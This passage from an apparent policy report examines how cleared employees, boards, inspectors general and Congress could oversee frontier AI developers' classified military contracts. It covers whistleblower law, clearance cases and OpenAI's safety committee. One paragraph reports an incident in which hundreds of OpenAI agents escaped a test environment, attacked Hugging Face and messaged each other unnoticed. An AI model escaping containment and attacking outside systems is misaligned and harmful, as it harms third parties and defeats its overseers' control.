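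An agency can revise its classification guide after the contract is signed, so a fact that staff could hear in January might be Secret by June. The contract would need a clause letting the company leave if new guidance blocked the promised answers, with enough notice for the military to move to another supplier. Ninety days might be too short, given that the Pentagon took more than six months to replace Claude. During the notice period, the company could tell its staff only that it could no longer answer, and it should get the agency to approve that statement before signing.

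## What can cleared employees do with what they know?

Cleared employees can lawfully report a troubling use of a model to inspectors general, certain officials and members of Congress. Federal law bars employers from punishing them for reporting illegal conduct, serious waste or danger, but it may not protect someone who reports a lawful use that breaks only the company's own limits. The government can also withdraw an employee's clearance, and courts seldom examine its reasons.

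### Who the cleared employees are

OpenAI has promised to supply the Pentagon with engineers who work inside military organisations and with cleared safety researchers who help improve its systems. Every cleared company also has a security officer, who manages clearances and reports violations to the government.

Need-to-know rules give each cleared employee only part of the information. Suppose a command uses a model to sort phone-location records. An engineer posted there might see the records and the analysts' questions, but not the legal advice the command received before it bought the data. A safety researcher might see that a classifier flagged forty prompts this month, but not what operation any of them was for. The security officer knows who has access to the system but may have no reason to open it. The three might have to share what they know to tell whether the command had broken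 a limit, and their clearances alone don't entitle them to do that.

Cleared employees also depend on their customer, the government, to keep their posts. The government decides who gets a clearance and who may enter a particular programme, and it can reverse either decision. If it suspends an engineer's clearance, she can no longer repair the model on the classified network, even if her employer wants to keep her there. An engineer who complains about a military command may be complaining about the organisation that controls her access.

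### The reporting laws

Three statutes protect contractors' staff from reprisals, and a separate "urgent concern" procedure takes complaints about intelligence work to Congress.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | Staff of Pentagon contractors, subcontractors and grantees, but not on intelligence agencies' work | Illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority tied to a contract; a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | Any member of Congress, inspectors general, Congress's auditors, Pentagon contract managers, law enforcement, courts, company staff who investigate misconduct | Reinstatement, back pay and costs, with a possible jury trial |
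| 50 U.S.C. § 3234 | Staff of contractors to the CIA, the NSA and four other named agencies | Any breach of federal law or rules; mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or danger | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the director of national intelligence, the intelligence committees | Left to the President |
| 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j) | Contractors' staff who lose a clearance or access | Much the same as § 3234 | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the director of national intelligence | Restored position and up to $300,000 in damages, but no court review |
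| Urgent concern procedure | Intelligence agencies' employees and contractors' staff | A serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | None of its own; the two statutes above forbid reprisals |

The Pentagon statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, offers the strongest remedy. An employee need only reasonably believe that her information is evidence of wrongdoing, which helps someone who knows only part of what happened. If her employer punishes her, she has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate and report. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order relief. If the agency refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, she can sue her employer in federal court and ask for a jury. No employment agreement can waive these rights.

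A company also cannot excuse a reprisal by saying a Pentagon official asked for it, unless the official had authority to issue a binding order and did so. That exception could matter a great deal on a classified network, where an agency can order the company to remove someone.

For intelligence work, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* forbids punishing employees, or threatening to punish them, for reporting wrongdoing. Since 2022, this has included ordinary as well as gross mismanagement. But the President decides how to enforce the law, and it gives employees no right to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) recorded disagreement over whether contractors' employees had enough protection. Congress has since widened the list of people contractors' employees may tell, but has not given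 them a right to sue.

Some employees may have no protection under either statute. The Pentagon law excludes work for any part of the intelligence community, which includes the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force. *Scope of subpart*, in the Pentagon's procurement rules, repeats this exclusion. The intelligence statute covers only six named agencies and any others the President designates. An engineer who maintains a model for Army intelligence could therefore be unprotected, unless the President has designated the unit she works for.

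The urgent concern procedure dates from a 1998 law that set out how to complain but did not protect employees from retaliation. An employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency head has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may go directly to the committees after notifying the agency head and getting instructions on how to handle the classified information involved.

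Disagreements about public policy do not count as urgent concerns. The definition can also exclude a complaint that an inspector general takes seriously. In 2019, an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks. Justice Department lawyers had advised him that it did not concern an intelligence activity. An engineer's complaint about how an ordinary military command chose its targets could fail for the same reason.

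### Do the protections reach other transaction agreements?

OpenAI's classified deal amends an "other transaction" agreement, and it is doubtful whether the Pentagon statute covers those. The statute protects employees of a "contractor" or "grantee", which it defines as someone awarded a contract or a grant. But Congress authorised other transactions as an alternative to contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. It also added grants to the statute by name in 2014 and personal services contractors in 2016, but has never added other transactions. A court that read the statute strictly would probably find that it doesn't protect OpenAI's engineer.

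Her lawyer could answer that the agreement is a contract in the ordinary sense, since both sides signed it and the Pentagon pays for the work. A judge might also doubt that Congress meant to protect a whistleblower who repairs trucks but not one who works on a military AI model. These arguments are reasonable, but she would risk her career by relying on them.

The answer may depend on how a company supplies its model to the government. An engineer whose company supplies a model through Palantir might count as a subcontractor's employee if Palantir holds an ordinary Pentagon contract. The two intelligence statutes refer to contractors without defining the word so narrowly, so an agency would find it harder to exclude other transactions from them.

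A developer could remove much of the doubt by having the Pentagon write the same protections into the agreement, along with the statute's duty to tell employees about them in writing. The Pentagon would give up very little by agreeing. Without such a clause, staff should at least ask the company's lawyers which kind of agreement covers their work.

### Lawful uses that break a company's limits

These laws all cover wrongdoing by the government or its contractors, and breaking an AI company's usage policy isn't necessarily wrongdoing. Suppose Google's contract says the military "should not" use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance. If an agency lawfully buys millions of Americans' location records and uses Gemini to sort them, it has broken neither the law nor a binding contract term. An engineer who reported this could not rely on the "violation of law" category and would have to argue that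 it was an abuse of authority or a danger to the public.

The Pentagon statute defines "abuse of authority" narrowly. The official must have acted arbitrarily and in a way inconsistent with the Pentagon's mission or the successful performance of a contract. A commander who tracked a former spouse would easily meet this definition, but one who followed a written policy with a lawyer's approval would not.

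A binding limit such as OpenAI's puts the employee in a better position, but a government breach of contract is still not clearly a "violation of law, rule, or regulation". Her case is stronger if the limit repeats an official rule. For example, if a military command let a model direct a weapon in breach of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, she could report a broken rule, with OpenAI's contract as supporting evidence.

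The person a cleared employee wants to tell may also lack clearance. The Pentagon statute protects disclosures to company staff whose job is to investigate misconduct, which may well include an ethics team. But it protects her only from reprisal and does not authorise her to share secrets. If she described an analyst's prompts to an uncleared ethics officer, she could break her nondisclosure agreement and the Espionage Act. She could say that she has a concern without giving details, but the officer might be unable to act on it.

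### When the government withdraws the clearance

*Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, explains why employees can do so little in court about a lost clearance. The Navy denied a civilian employee a clearance and then removed him from his job, which required one. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of the clearance denial. It reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about whether someone will keep secrets, and that the Constitution gives that judgment to the President and the agencies under him.

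Lower courts have since applied *Egan* to private contractors. Dana Johnson had worked for the defence company Raytheon for thirty years, most recently as an engineer on a secret Navy programme. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *Johnson v. Raytheon* (Dennis, 2024), Johnson told supervisors that the company was misleading the Navy about faulty radar software and damaged equipment. He never used Raytheon's or the Navy's official reporting channels. A Raytheon security employee twice told him to stop discussing problems with the Navy.

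In January 2015, Raytheon reported Johnson to the Navy for suspected security violations. The Navy found that he had run an unauthorised network-scanning program more than 100 times and had used a computer reserved for other work. It revoked his access to the programme, the Pentagon revoked his clearance, and Raytheon fired him that October. Johnson maintained that the company had falsely accused him because he spoke up.

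The appeals court ruled in February 2024 that it could not decide whether Raytheon's reason for firing Johnson was a pretext, because that would have required examining the government's reason for revoking his clearance. It could consider only the instruction not to talk to the Navy, and held that this was not retaliation because it would not have deterred a reasonable worker, according to Justia's *Johnson v. Raytheon* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, nine years after he lost his job (Wilson (2024), in *High Court Rejects Ex-Raytheon Worker's Retaliation Suit*).

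Judge Stephen Higginson warned in dissent that the ruling would "essentially immunize government contractors" whenever an employee had lost a clearance. He had a point, because a manager who wants to be rid of a critic can look for a security violation and report it. If the government acts on the report, the dismissal becomes very hard to challenge. But the Navy did its own forensic audit, and more than 100 unauthorised scans of a protected network would worry any security officer. The courts never established which explanation was true.

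Employees have sometimes done better. *Fifth Circuit Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, discusses five suits by contractors' employees over a lost clearance or lost access. Courts declined to review the security decision in two, including Johnson's, and were willing to hear the other three, though one of those three employees then lost because he had not stated a valid claim. Five reported cases are too few to give a success rate, and they leave out everyone who never sued.

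The most useful precedent for AI companies' staff comes from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), an engineer accepted that the government had denied him a clearance but argued that his job did not need one, since Raytheon had kept other engineers after they lost theirs. The court could examine the company's decision without questioning the government's, so it let the discrimination case proceed. Most jobs at a frontier developer need no clearance, so an engineer who lost hers could point to dozens of jobs she could still do, whereas Johnson had offered no evidence that Raytheon could move him to another job.

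Congress has created an appeal within the government for people who lose a clearance because they reported wrongdoing. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a contractor's employee has 90 days to appeal to the agency that hired the company, and then 60 days to appeal to the director of national intelligence. She only has to show that her disclosure contributed to the decision. The agency can still win by showing that it would probably have made the same decision without the disclosure, and its view of the security threat receives "the utmost deference". She cannot appeal if the agency suspends her clearance for up to a year to investigate her, or for longer if it certifies that it needs more time.

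A year's suspension could end an engineer's classified career before anyone decides whether she did anything wrong. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, guidance from the inspectors general, directs employees who suspect retaliation to complain to their agency's inspector general. The statute binds officials who make or recommend clearance decisions, but it doesn't clearly apply to a company security officer who files a damaging report. The other two statutes might.

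The courts still follow *Egan*. In April 2026, another appeals court ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said his clearance had stalled in retaliation for discrimination complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). The judges corrected the lower court's reasoning by calling *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", but they did not revive his claim.

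### What the AI laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but it adds little for employees who work on classified networks. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee may report that a developer has violated SB 53's requirements. Only "covered employees", who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic danger and no law has been broken. A cleared safety researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who installs software for a military command may not. SB 53 also applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

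Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The text published by FindLaw excludes "Lawful activity of the federal government", so a lawful air strike would not count however many people it killed. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that lawful government activity can be deadly, citing the atomic tests in Nevada. The exclusion removes most of what a cleared employee might want to report, though it can be defended on the practical ground that a state should not judge federal military operations.

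Under California law, covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or certain colleagues. That law cannot clear the attorney general's staff to receive classified federal information, so the federal authority is usually the only safe choice outside the company.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is broader. It would forbid reprisals against employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, even if nobody had broken a law (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Employees could report the danger to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, with double back pay (LegisLetter, *S. 1792*). A cleared researcher who found that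 a model regularly invented facts about possible targets would have a good claim to protection, but she could still share classified details only with people authorised to receive them.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026. That month, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical version, which also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment had a better chance of a vote because Congress passes a defence bill every year. In November, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) treated AI legislation as a job for the incoming Congress and warned of a possible presidential veto. Grassley will have to reintroduce his bill if the current Congress doesn't pass it before ending in January.

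Congress could also weaken California's law. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The House draft, called the Great American AI Act, includes its own whistleblower protections.

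### One engineer's options

Suppose a cleared OpenAI engineer works at a military command. She sees an analyst upload phone-location records bought from a broker and ask the model to list everyone who attended a protest in Chicago, with their home addresses. OpenAI's published contract language bans deliberate tracking of Americans with commercially acquired data, so this looks like a breach. The request might still be lawful, because US agencies have bought such records without a warrant. It might also break the Pentagon's rules on collecting information about Americans, and she has no way of knowing what approvals the analyst had.

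She should write her account on the classified system and describe a possible violation of law or Pentagon rules as well as a breach of contract, because the statutes more clearly protect reports of such violations. She shouldn't copy the prompt or search other commands' logs for more examples. Unauthorised searching would give the government a separate reason to revoke her clearance, as it did with Johnson.

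| Listener | What she may say |
|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Everything relevant, through a classified channel |
| The Pentagon official who manages the contract | Everything relevant, if he has the right clearance and access |
| A member of Congress or a committee | The classified details only through cleared staff and a secure channel |
| Cleared OpenAI lawyer or safety researcher | The details, if that person's work on the contract requires them |
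| Her own lawyer | Unclassified facts only, until the agency authorises more |
| OpenAI's uncleared ethics team | That she has a concern about a government project and has reported it through official channels |
| Uncleared colleagues | Possibly that she has left or refused the work, but not what she saw |
| A reporter | Nothing classified; even unclassified details may need approval |

The inspector general is probably her best first choice, because the office can receive classified information and she does not have to prove that OpenAI's contract forbids the use. She should also tell someone at OpenAI who may lawfully hear the details, since only the company can decide to end the contract for a breach. If OpenAI has not assigned a cleared person to check whether its limits are being followed, she may find that nobody there has a need to know.

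The federal statutes above protect her for disclosing information, but they give her no general right to refuse an assignment. California law protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but she would have to show that the search was illegal, and the evidence is secret. A sensible manager at OpenAI would let her move to civilian work, which the company could do without admitting anything.

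Whether she can tell her colleagues about the refusal depends on what telling them would reveal. If her assignment is unclassified, she could usually lawfully say, "I've stopped working on a government project and can't discuss why," since this is a statement about her own job. Saying "I refused because they broke our surveillance limits" would confirm something she learned from classified records, even though it names no command or protester. If everyone in her office knows where she was posted, even the first statement may reveal too much, particularly on the day a newspaper reports that the military has been tracking protesters. On some special access programmes, she could not even acknowledge the project.

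She should ask the security officer to approve her wording, ideally in writing, before she uses it. The whistleblower statutes don't list ordinary colleagues among the people she may tell, so OpenAI could still have grounds to discipline her for a lawful remark to them if it broke a confidentiality rule. The company could promise not to punish anyone for saying that they had declined a government project. That promise would reveal no secrets, and if four engineers left the same contract in a year, their colleagues would at least know to ask management why.

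## Could directors or trustees stand in for staff?

Directors or trustees could check classified work on the staff's behalf if they held clearances, had a reason under the contract to look, and could tell staff something afterwards. No body at a frontier developer clearly meets all three conditions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest because it can halt a model's release, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract.

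A board has authority over the company's contracts, so directors can order management to renegotiate a deal or leave it. A cleared engineer lacks that authority but can report a troubling prompt to an inspector general.

### Who must hold a clearance, and who is shut out

Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, part of the industrial security rule, a cleared company's senior management official must hold a clearance and "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations." The official stays accountable for those operations even after delegating the work. At least one executive must therefore know what classified work happens on the company's own premises. This duty is much less useful when the customer runs the model. Anthropic's senior official, for example, could have known everything the company did with classified material without ever seeing a prompt.

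The company must also list anyone who owns a majority of it, or who can influence its management or its classified contracts. That normally includes the directors. The company's security regulator then either requires them to get clearances or lets the board formally exclude them. To exclude a director, the board resolves that the director will not need or have access to classified information and "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely ..." the company's handling of classified contracts.

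Suppose two of a developer's nine directors hold clearances, and all nine vote on renewing an $80 million contract for software that tracks ships. The other seven share responsibility for the contract and can know its price and general purpose, but they aren't allowed to examine the work. They can't be told, for example, that troops went to the wrong ship because the model confused it with another. Even the two cleared directors would need an official reason to be told.

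The second half of the resolution is awkward for a director who wants to act as a check. If she could vote to end a contract because she disliked how the military used the model, the regulator might conclude that her position does let her affect classified work, and insist that she get a clearance. That would help the staff, because a director can get a clearance because of her position, while an ethics reviewer generally can't get one unless the contract makes the review part of the work.

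A board can also exclude whole organisations. The *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018) from the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, contains template resolutions for excluding a parent company. The regulator assesses parent and subsidiary separately, and if it decides that the parent needs a clearance, eCFR requires one at least as high as the subsidiary's. At companies that the US nuclear regulator oversees, the exclusion wording in NRC's *§ 95.18 Key personnel* covers trustees as well as directors.

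Excluded directors do learn something from the company's annual inspection of its own security, since the senior official certifies that the other listed managers have heard the results. But the inspection covers how well the company guarded its secrets, not what the customer asked the model.

### Committees built to keep owners out

The only established model for a cleared committee inside a private company is the one used for contractors with foreign owners. If a French group bought an American firm that maintained software on a classified network, the US government would want to keep the new owner from gaining access to classified information. How it would do this depends on how much power the owner has over the firm.

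| Foreign owner's position | Arrangement | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Not entitled to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the owner has no unauthorised access |
| Entitled to a seat, but not in control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared outsider joins the board |
| In control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority |
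| In control, but gives up its votes | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens cast the owner's votes |

Under a proxy agreement, the US government must approve the people who cast the owner's votes. They all join the board and run the company with "complete freedom to act independently" of the owner, though the owner may keep a say over major steps such as a merger or bankruptcy. The owner collects the profits but may not examine the company's classified work, so it knows about as little about that work as an uncleared engineer does.

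Every arrangement in the table except the board resolution requires a government security committee, which is a permanent committee of the board. It consists of the cleared outsiders and any company officers on the board who hold clearances. The committee makes sure the company follows the secrecy rules and investigates violations. The company's security officer works under the committee's authority, and management needs the committee chair's agreement to appoint or replace that officer.

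The committee answers to the government. Its members meet the security regulator at least once a year, and the chair submits an annual report describing every breach of the arrangement, "whether inadvertent or intentional". DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* also requires the outsiders to ensure that the agency hears of any known attempt to violate the agreement. This can cause friction with the company. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025) advises companies on the difficulty of removing a problematic outside director who may complain to the government about improper control.

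GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed these agreements in 1996 and described two purposes, which were to stop foreign interests from getting classified information and to reduce the risk that foreign control would harm classified contracts. Neither purpose involves the staff or the public, so a committee could do its job perfectly without telling them anything.

A May 2026 proposal would extend these rules to contractors without clearances. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists a single non-US director, a large foreign shareholding or an important foreign contract as possible triggers. AI developers raise money and sell products worldwide, so some could end up with government-approved outsiders on their boards for reasons unrelated to their employees' concerns.

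### What would have to change

The foreign-ownership arrangement shows that the government can tolerate cleared outsiders who sit inside a private company, overrule its managers on security and report problems without the managers' permission. A committee for staff would need similar people, but instead of checking whether the company kept a file from its foreign owner, they would have to check whether a military command used the AI model to profile people who weren't under investigation. Overseeing the security of files doesn't entitle anyone to read an analyst's prompts, so the contract would have to make reading them part of the committee's job.

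New proxy holders must be "completely disinterested individuals" with no earlier involvement with the company or its foreign owner. Members who stood in for staff would need the same independence from the company's government sales team. They should have no bonus that depends on military contracts, and probably no recent job at the agency that bought the model.

Someone other than management would have to choose the directors or trustees. Staff could elect them, or a nonprofit parent could appoint them, but the government would still control clearances and access. A military command could keep a candidate it disliked out of its programme.

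Reporting is the hardest thing to change. The existing committees can give the government a full account, but staff could receive only an unclassified extract. The government accepts these committees because they protect its secrets. It has much less reason to accept a committee that judges its conduct, and the industrial security rule doesn't require it to.

### Four tests for a stand-in body

To stand in for staff, directors or trustees must first be able to read the contract and at least some evidence of how the customer uses the model. Otherwise, they will know no more than the staff they represent.

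It must also be independent of the sales team. Microsoft's first review of its Israeli military work, for example, relied on assurances from the local staff closest to the customer.

Power to act matters because a body that finds a violation and can only write a memo leaves the decision with the executives who signed the deal. It should at least be able to delay a deployment or force management to reconsider. (Turner's proposed Review Body, which executives could override, would be weak here.)

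Finally, the body must be able to report something to staff. One unclassified sentence a year would be enough to start, provided management couldn't suppress it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company selling OpenAI's models. It existed before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the committee stay there with defined powers. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment" and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not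 its shareholders' profits.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. The advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) reported this testimony. It came out only because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, and staff should be able to learn what the committee does without a lawsuit.

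Whether the committee's authority covers the Pentagon deal depends on what "safety and security" means, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. On a narrow reading, the committee would ask whether a model might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. On a broader one, it could also ask whether an agency was using the model to track protesters. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say whether the committee reviewed the contract. In its account of the deal, OpenAI relies on classifiers, contract terms and cleared employees, and does not mention the board or the committee.

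Kolter may also lack access to classified information. He sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety. These rights are generous for ordinary business, but if the company's directors are themselves excluded from classified information, the rights don't give him access to it either. Separately, if the regulator let OpenAI exclude the nonprofit as a parent organisation, the nonprofit's committee would be formally shut out of the classified work it is supposed to oversee. Delaware's published conditions do not address clearances.

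Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA until 2024, serves on both boards and joined the committee that year. He could probably understand a log of military prompts better than anyone else at OpenAI, and would be hard to mislead about it. But his past service doesn't establish a need to know about a current contract, and employees worried about surveillance may not want a former NSA director to be the only person checking on their behalf.

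Most of his colleagues also have divided duties. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, counted only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who were not also on the company's board. The two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board and the committee in September. Christiano's appointment makes the committee more independent and more expert. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If the committee oversees classified work, that oversight does not yet meet this standard.

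The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any dedicated staff. That could matter in an incident like this summer's, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Employees had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May, but it is unclear whether anyone told the committee. The incident did not involve classified work, so secrecy law did not stop anyone from telling Kolter. On a classified network, the committee would depend even more on what others chose to tell it.

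Some staff already treat the committee as the place to take their concerns. In October, three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to it after OpenAI fired them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denied punishing them for raising safety concerns and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The dispute did not concern the Pentagon, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. But a committee standing in for staff needs employees to bring it problems, and they will hesitate if they don't know which documents they may share with it.

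In November, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise its leaders and help its teams understand the "operational needs" of national security institutions. The appointment makes sense for a military supplier, but it gives the customer's views more weight inside the company. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover secure on-site work, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which are largely the matters that a body standing in for staff would have to settle. The assessors would still need clearances and the Pentagon's consent to study a model in use on a classified network.

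### Anthropic, Google and SpaceX

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees can influence a contract indirectly, by choosing directors who will defend or drop Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, argues that such limits are brittle because a new chief executive or board could quietly rewrite them. A trust might slow that down, but neither voters nor employees elect the trustees.

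The trust also can't see more than the company does. Anthropic had no access to the Pentagon's prompts, so even a trustee with the highest clearance would have found no logs at the company. Trustees who choose directors have some influence over management, so the security regulator could require them to get clearances or be excluded from access to classified information.

Anthropic's national security advisory council, announced in 2025, includes former senators and senior defence and intelligence officials. They know which questions to ask about a classified programme. However, their role is to advise Anthropic on its work with governments, which puts them close to sales, and management can ignore their advice.

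The abandoned drone bid suggests that Google's internal contract review has real influence. But a review before signing can't catch a use that a military command thinks of a year later, and under Google's reported terms, its reviewers can't check how Gemini is used once it is running on an air-gapped network.

SpaceX has the most power of any of these bodies because it owns xAI and can change or end its contracts. It also launches spy satellites for the US government, so it already has staff with security clearances and long experience of classified work. But this business makes it the least independent, because a director who objected to how analysts used Grok would be criticizing one of SpaceX's most important customers.

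The table applies the four tests to these bodies, with the foreign-ownership committee for comparison.

| Body | Access | Independence from sales | Power to act | Report to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government security committee | Cleared, but for security matters | Strong for its outside members | Strong on security | Reports to the government instead |
| OpenAI's committee | Clearances and contract access undisclosed | Partial | Can halt releases; power over contracts unclear | No regular report known |
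| Anthropic's trust | No view of the Pentagon's prompts | Fairly strong | Indirect, through directors | Unclear |
| Anthropic's advisory council | No view of the Pentagon's prompts | Weak | Advice only | Unclear |
| Google's contract review | Proposed contracts, but not later use | Weak | Can lead Google to drop a bid | Unclear |
| SpaceX's board | Possible for cleared directors with a need to know | Very weak | Full | Unclear |

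OpenAI could strengthen its committee's position without a new law. It could first tell staff whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract, since a yes or no would reveal nothing about an operation. It could then ask the Pentagon to clear at least one committee member who is not on the company's board, and to write into the contract that this person may read a sample of the prompts OpenAI's classifiers flag. Once a year the committee might tell employees, "We reviewed three classified deployments, read flagged prompts from one, and required a change." If the Pentagon refused to show anyone the prompts, the committee could report that instead.

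## Could inspectors, Congress or courts stand in for staff?

Public bodies can see far more classified work than any company committee, and some can force the Pentagon to hand over records. But they mostly check whether the government obeyed the law, while employees also want to know whether it stayed within their company's limits. Much of what these bodies find stays secret, and dismissals and staff cuts have weakened several of them since January 2025.

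| Body | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all Pentagon records, including classified ones | Documents and testimony, including from contractors |
| Operational test office | Test plans and results for military systems | Pentagon test data |
| Armed services and intelligence committees | Classified reports and briefings | Documents and witnesses, usually only if the majority party agrees |
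| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records, with more difficulty at intelligence agencies | Agency records, through a court if necessary |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes | Agency records; company records only through the attorney general |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that developers agree to submit | Nothing |

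### Inspectors general

An inspector general could investigate almost anything an AI company's staff might worry about. The office has investigators with security clearances, who could read a command's prompts and question the analyst who wrote them. The defence secretary can stop an investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence if he decides national security requires it, but he has to tell Congress.

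The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) reported in November 2024 that some of the Pentagon AI office's work was overdue. Two months later, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate Storch or the seven others who had sued.

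The DoD Office of Inspector General has continued to examine AI. In September 2025, it began evaluating software that helps to screen recruits' medical records. In February 2026, it completed a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had integrated Maven. That report is classified, but in June the office listed it among earlier work when announcing a follow-up evaluation of its AI recommendations. The same month, the office announced an evaluation of another programme and classified even the evaluation's objective.

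An engineer whose model runs in Maven can therefore learn that inspectors looked at the system, but not what they found or whether they examined her model. The office could tell her more without naming an operation, for example by publishing how many recommendations it made and how many the agency accepted.

### The people who test the models

The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions before the military relies on it. Its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A test might show that an AI model invents details when an intercepted message is garbled, and the staff who trained the model would want to know that.

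In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half, to 46 people. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the cut "speaks for itself", and that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon took to make its four AI awards that summer. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the Senate's draft defence bill would give the office the added job of testing autonomous weapons and military AI against adversaries who adapt.

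Officials can also skip tests. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing and other checks. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that this is risky because the Pentagon is also losing the contracting staff who would have to judge when a waiver is safe. Officials have reason to test faster rather than skip tests, since speed matters in a war and a year-long test would be useless for a model that its developer replaces every few months. But an office with half its staff will struggle to speed up testing.

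The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests commercial models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so it cannot demand the government version of a model or inspect a military network. Its staff could tell an engineer whether a model can do something dangerous, but not whether an analyst has asked it to.

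### Auditors and the privacy board

GAO's auditors work for Congress, and only Congress can remove the head of the office, a protection that looks more valuable after the dismissals of 2025. GAO's last permanent head, Gene Dodaro, finished his 15-year term in December 2025, and a deputy became acting head.

GAO may also be able to examine the AI companies' own records. Federal law normally requires Pentagon prototype agreements worth more than $5 million to allow this, and the ceilings on the 2025 AI agreements were far above that amount. The Pentagon can waive the requirement, and some companies that have accepted no other recent government audit are exempt. Where the requirement applies, GAO could compare what a developer told its staff about a contract with what it told the Pentagon, though someone in Congress would probably have to request that audit.

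The privacy board was created to check that counterterrorism programmes respect civil liberties, which makes it the natural body to examine AI searches of Americans' data. In January 2025, Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. That left one member, but the board needs three to open an investigation or adopt a report. A district judge found two of the dismissals unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling, which returned the board to one member. Even a full board could not review most military targeting, because its remit covers only counterterrorism.

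### What Congress has already required

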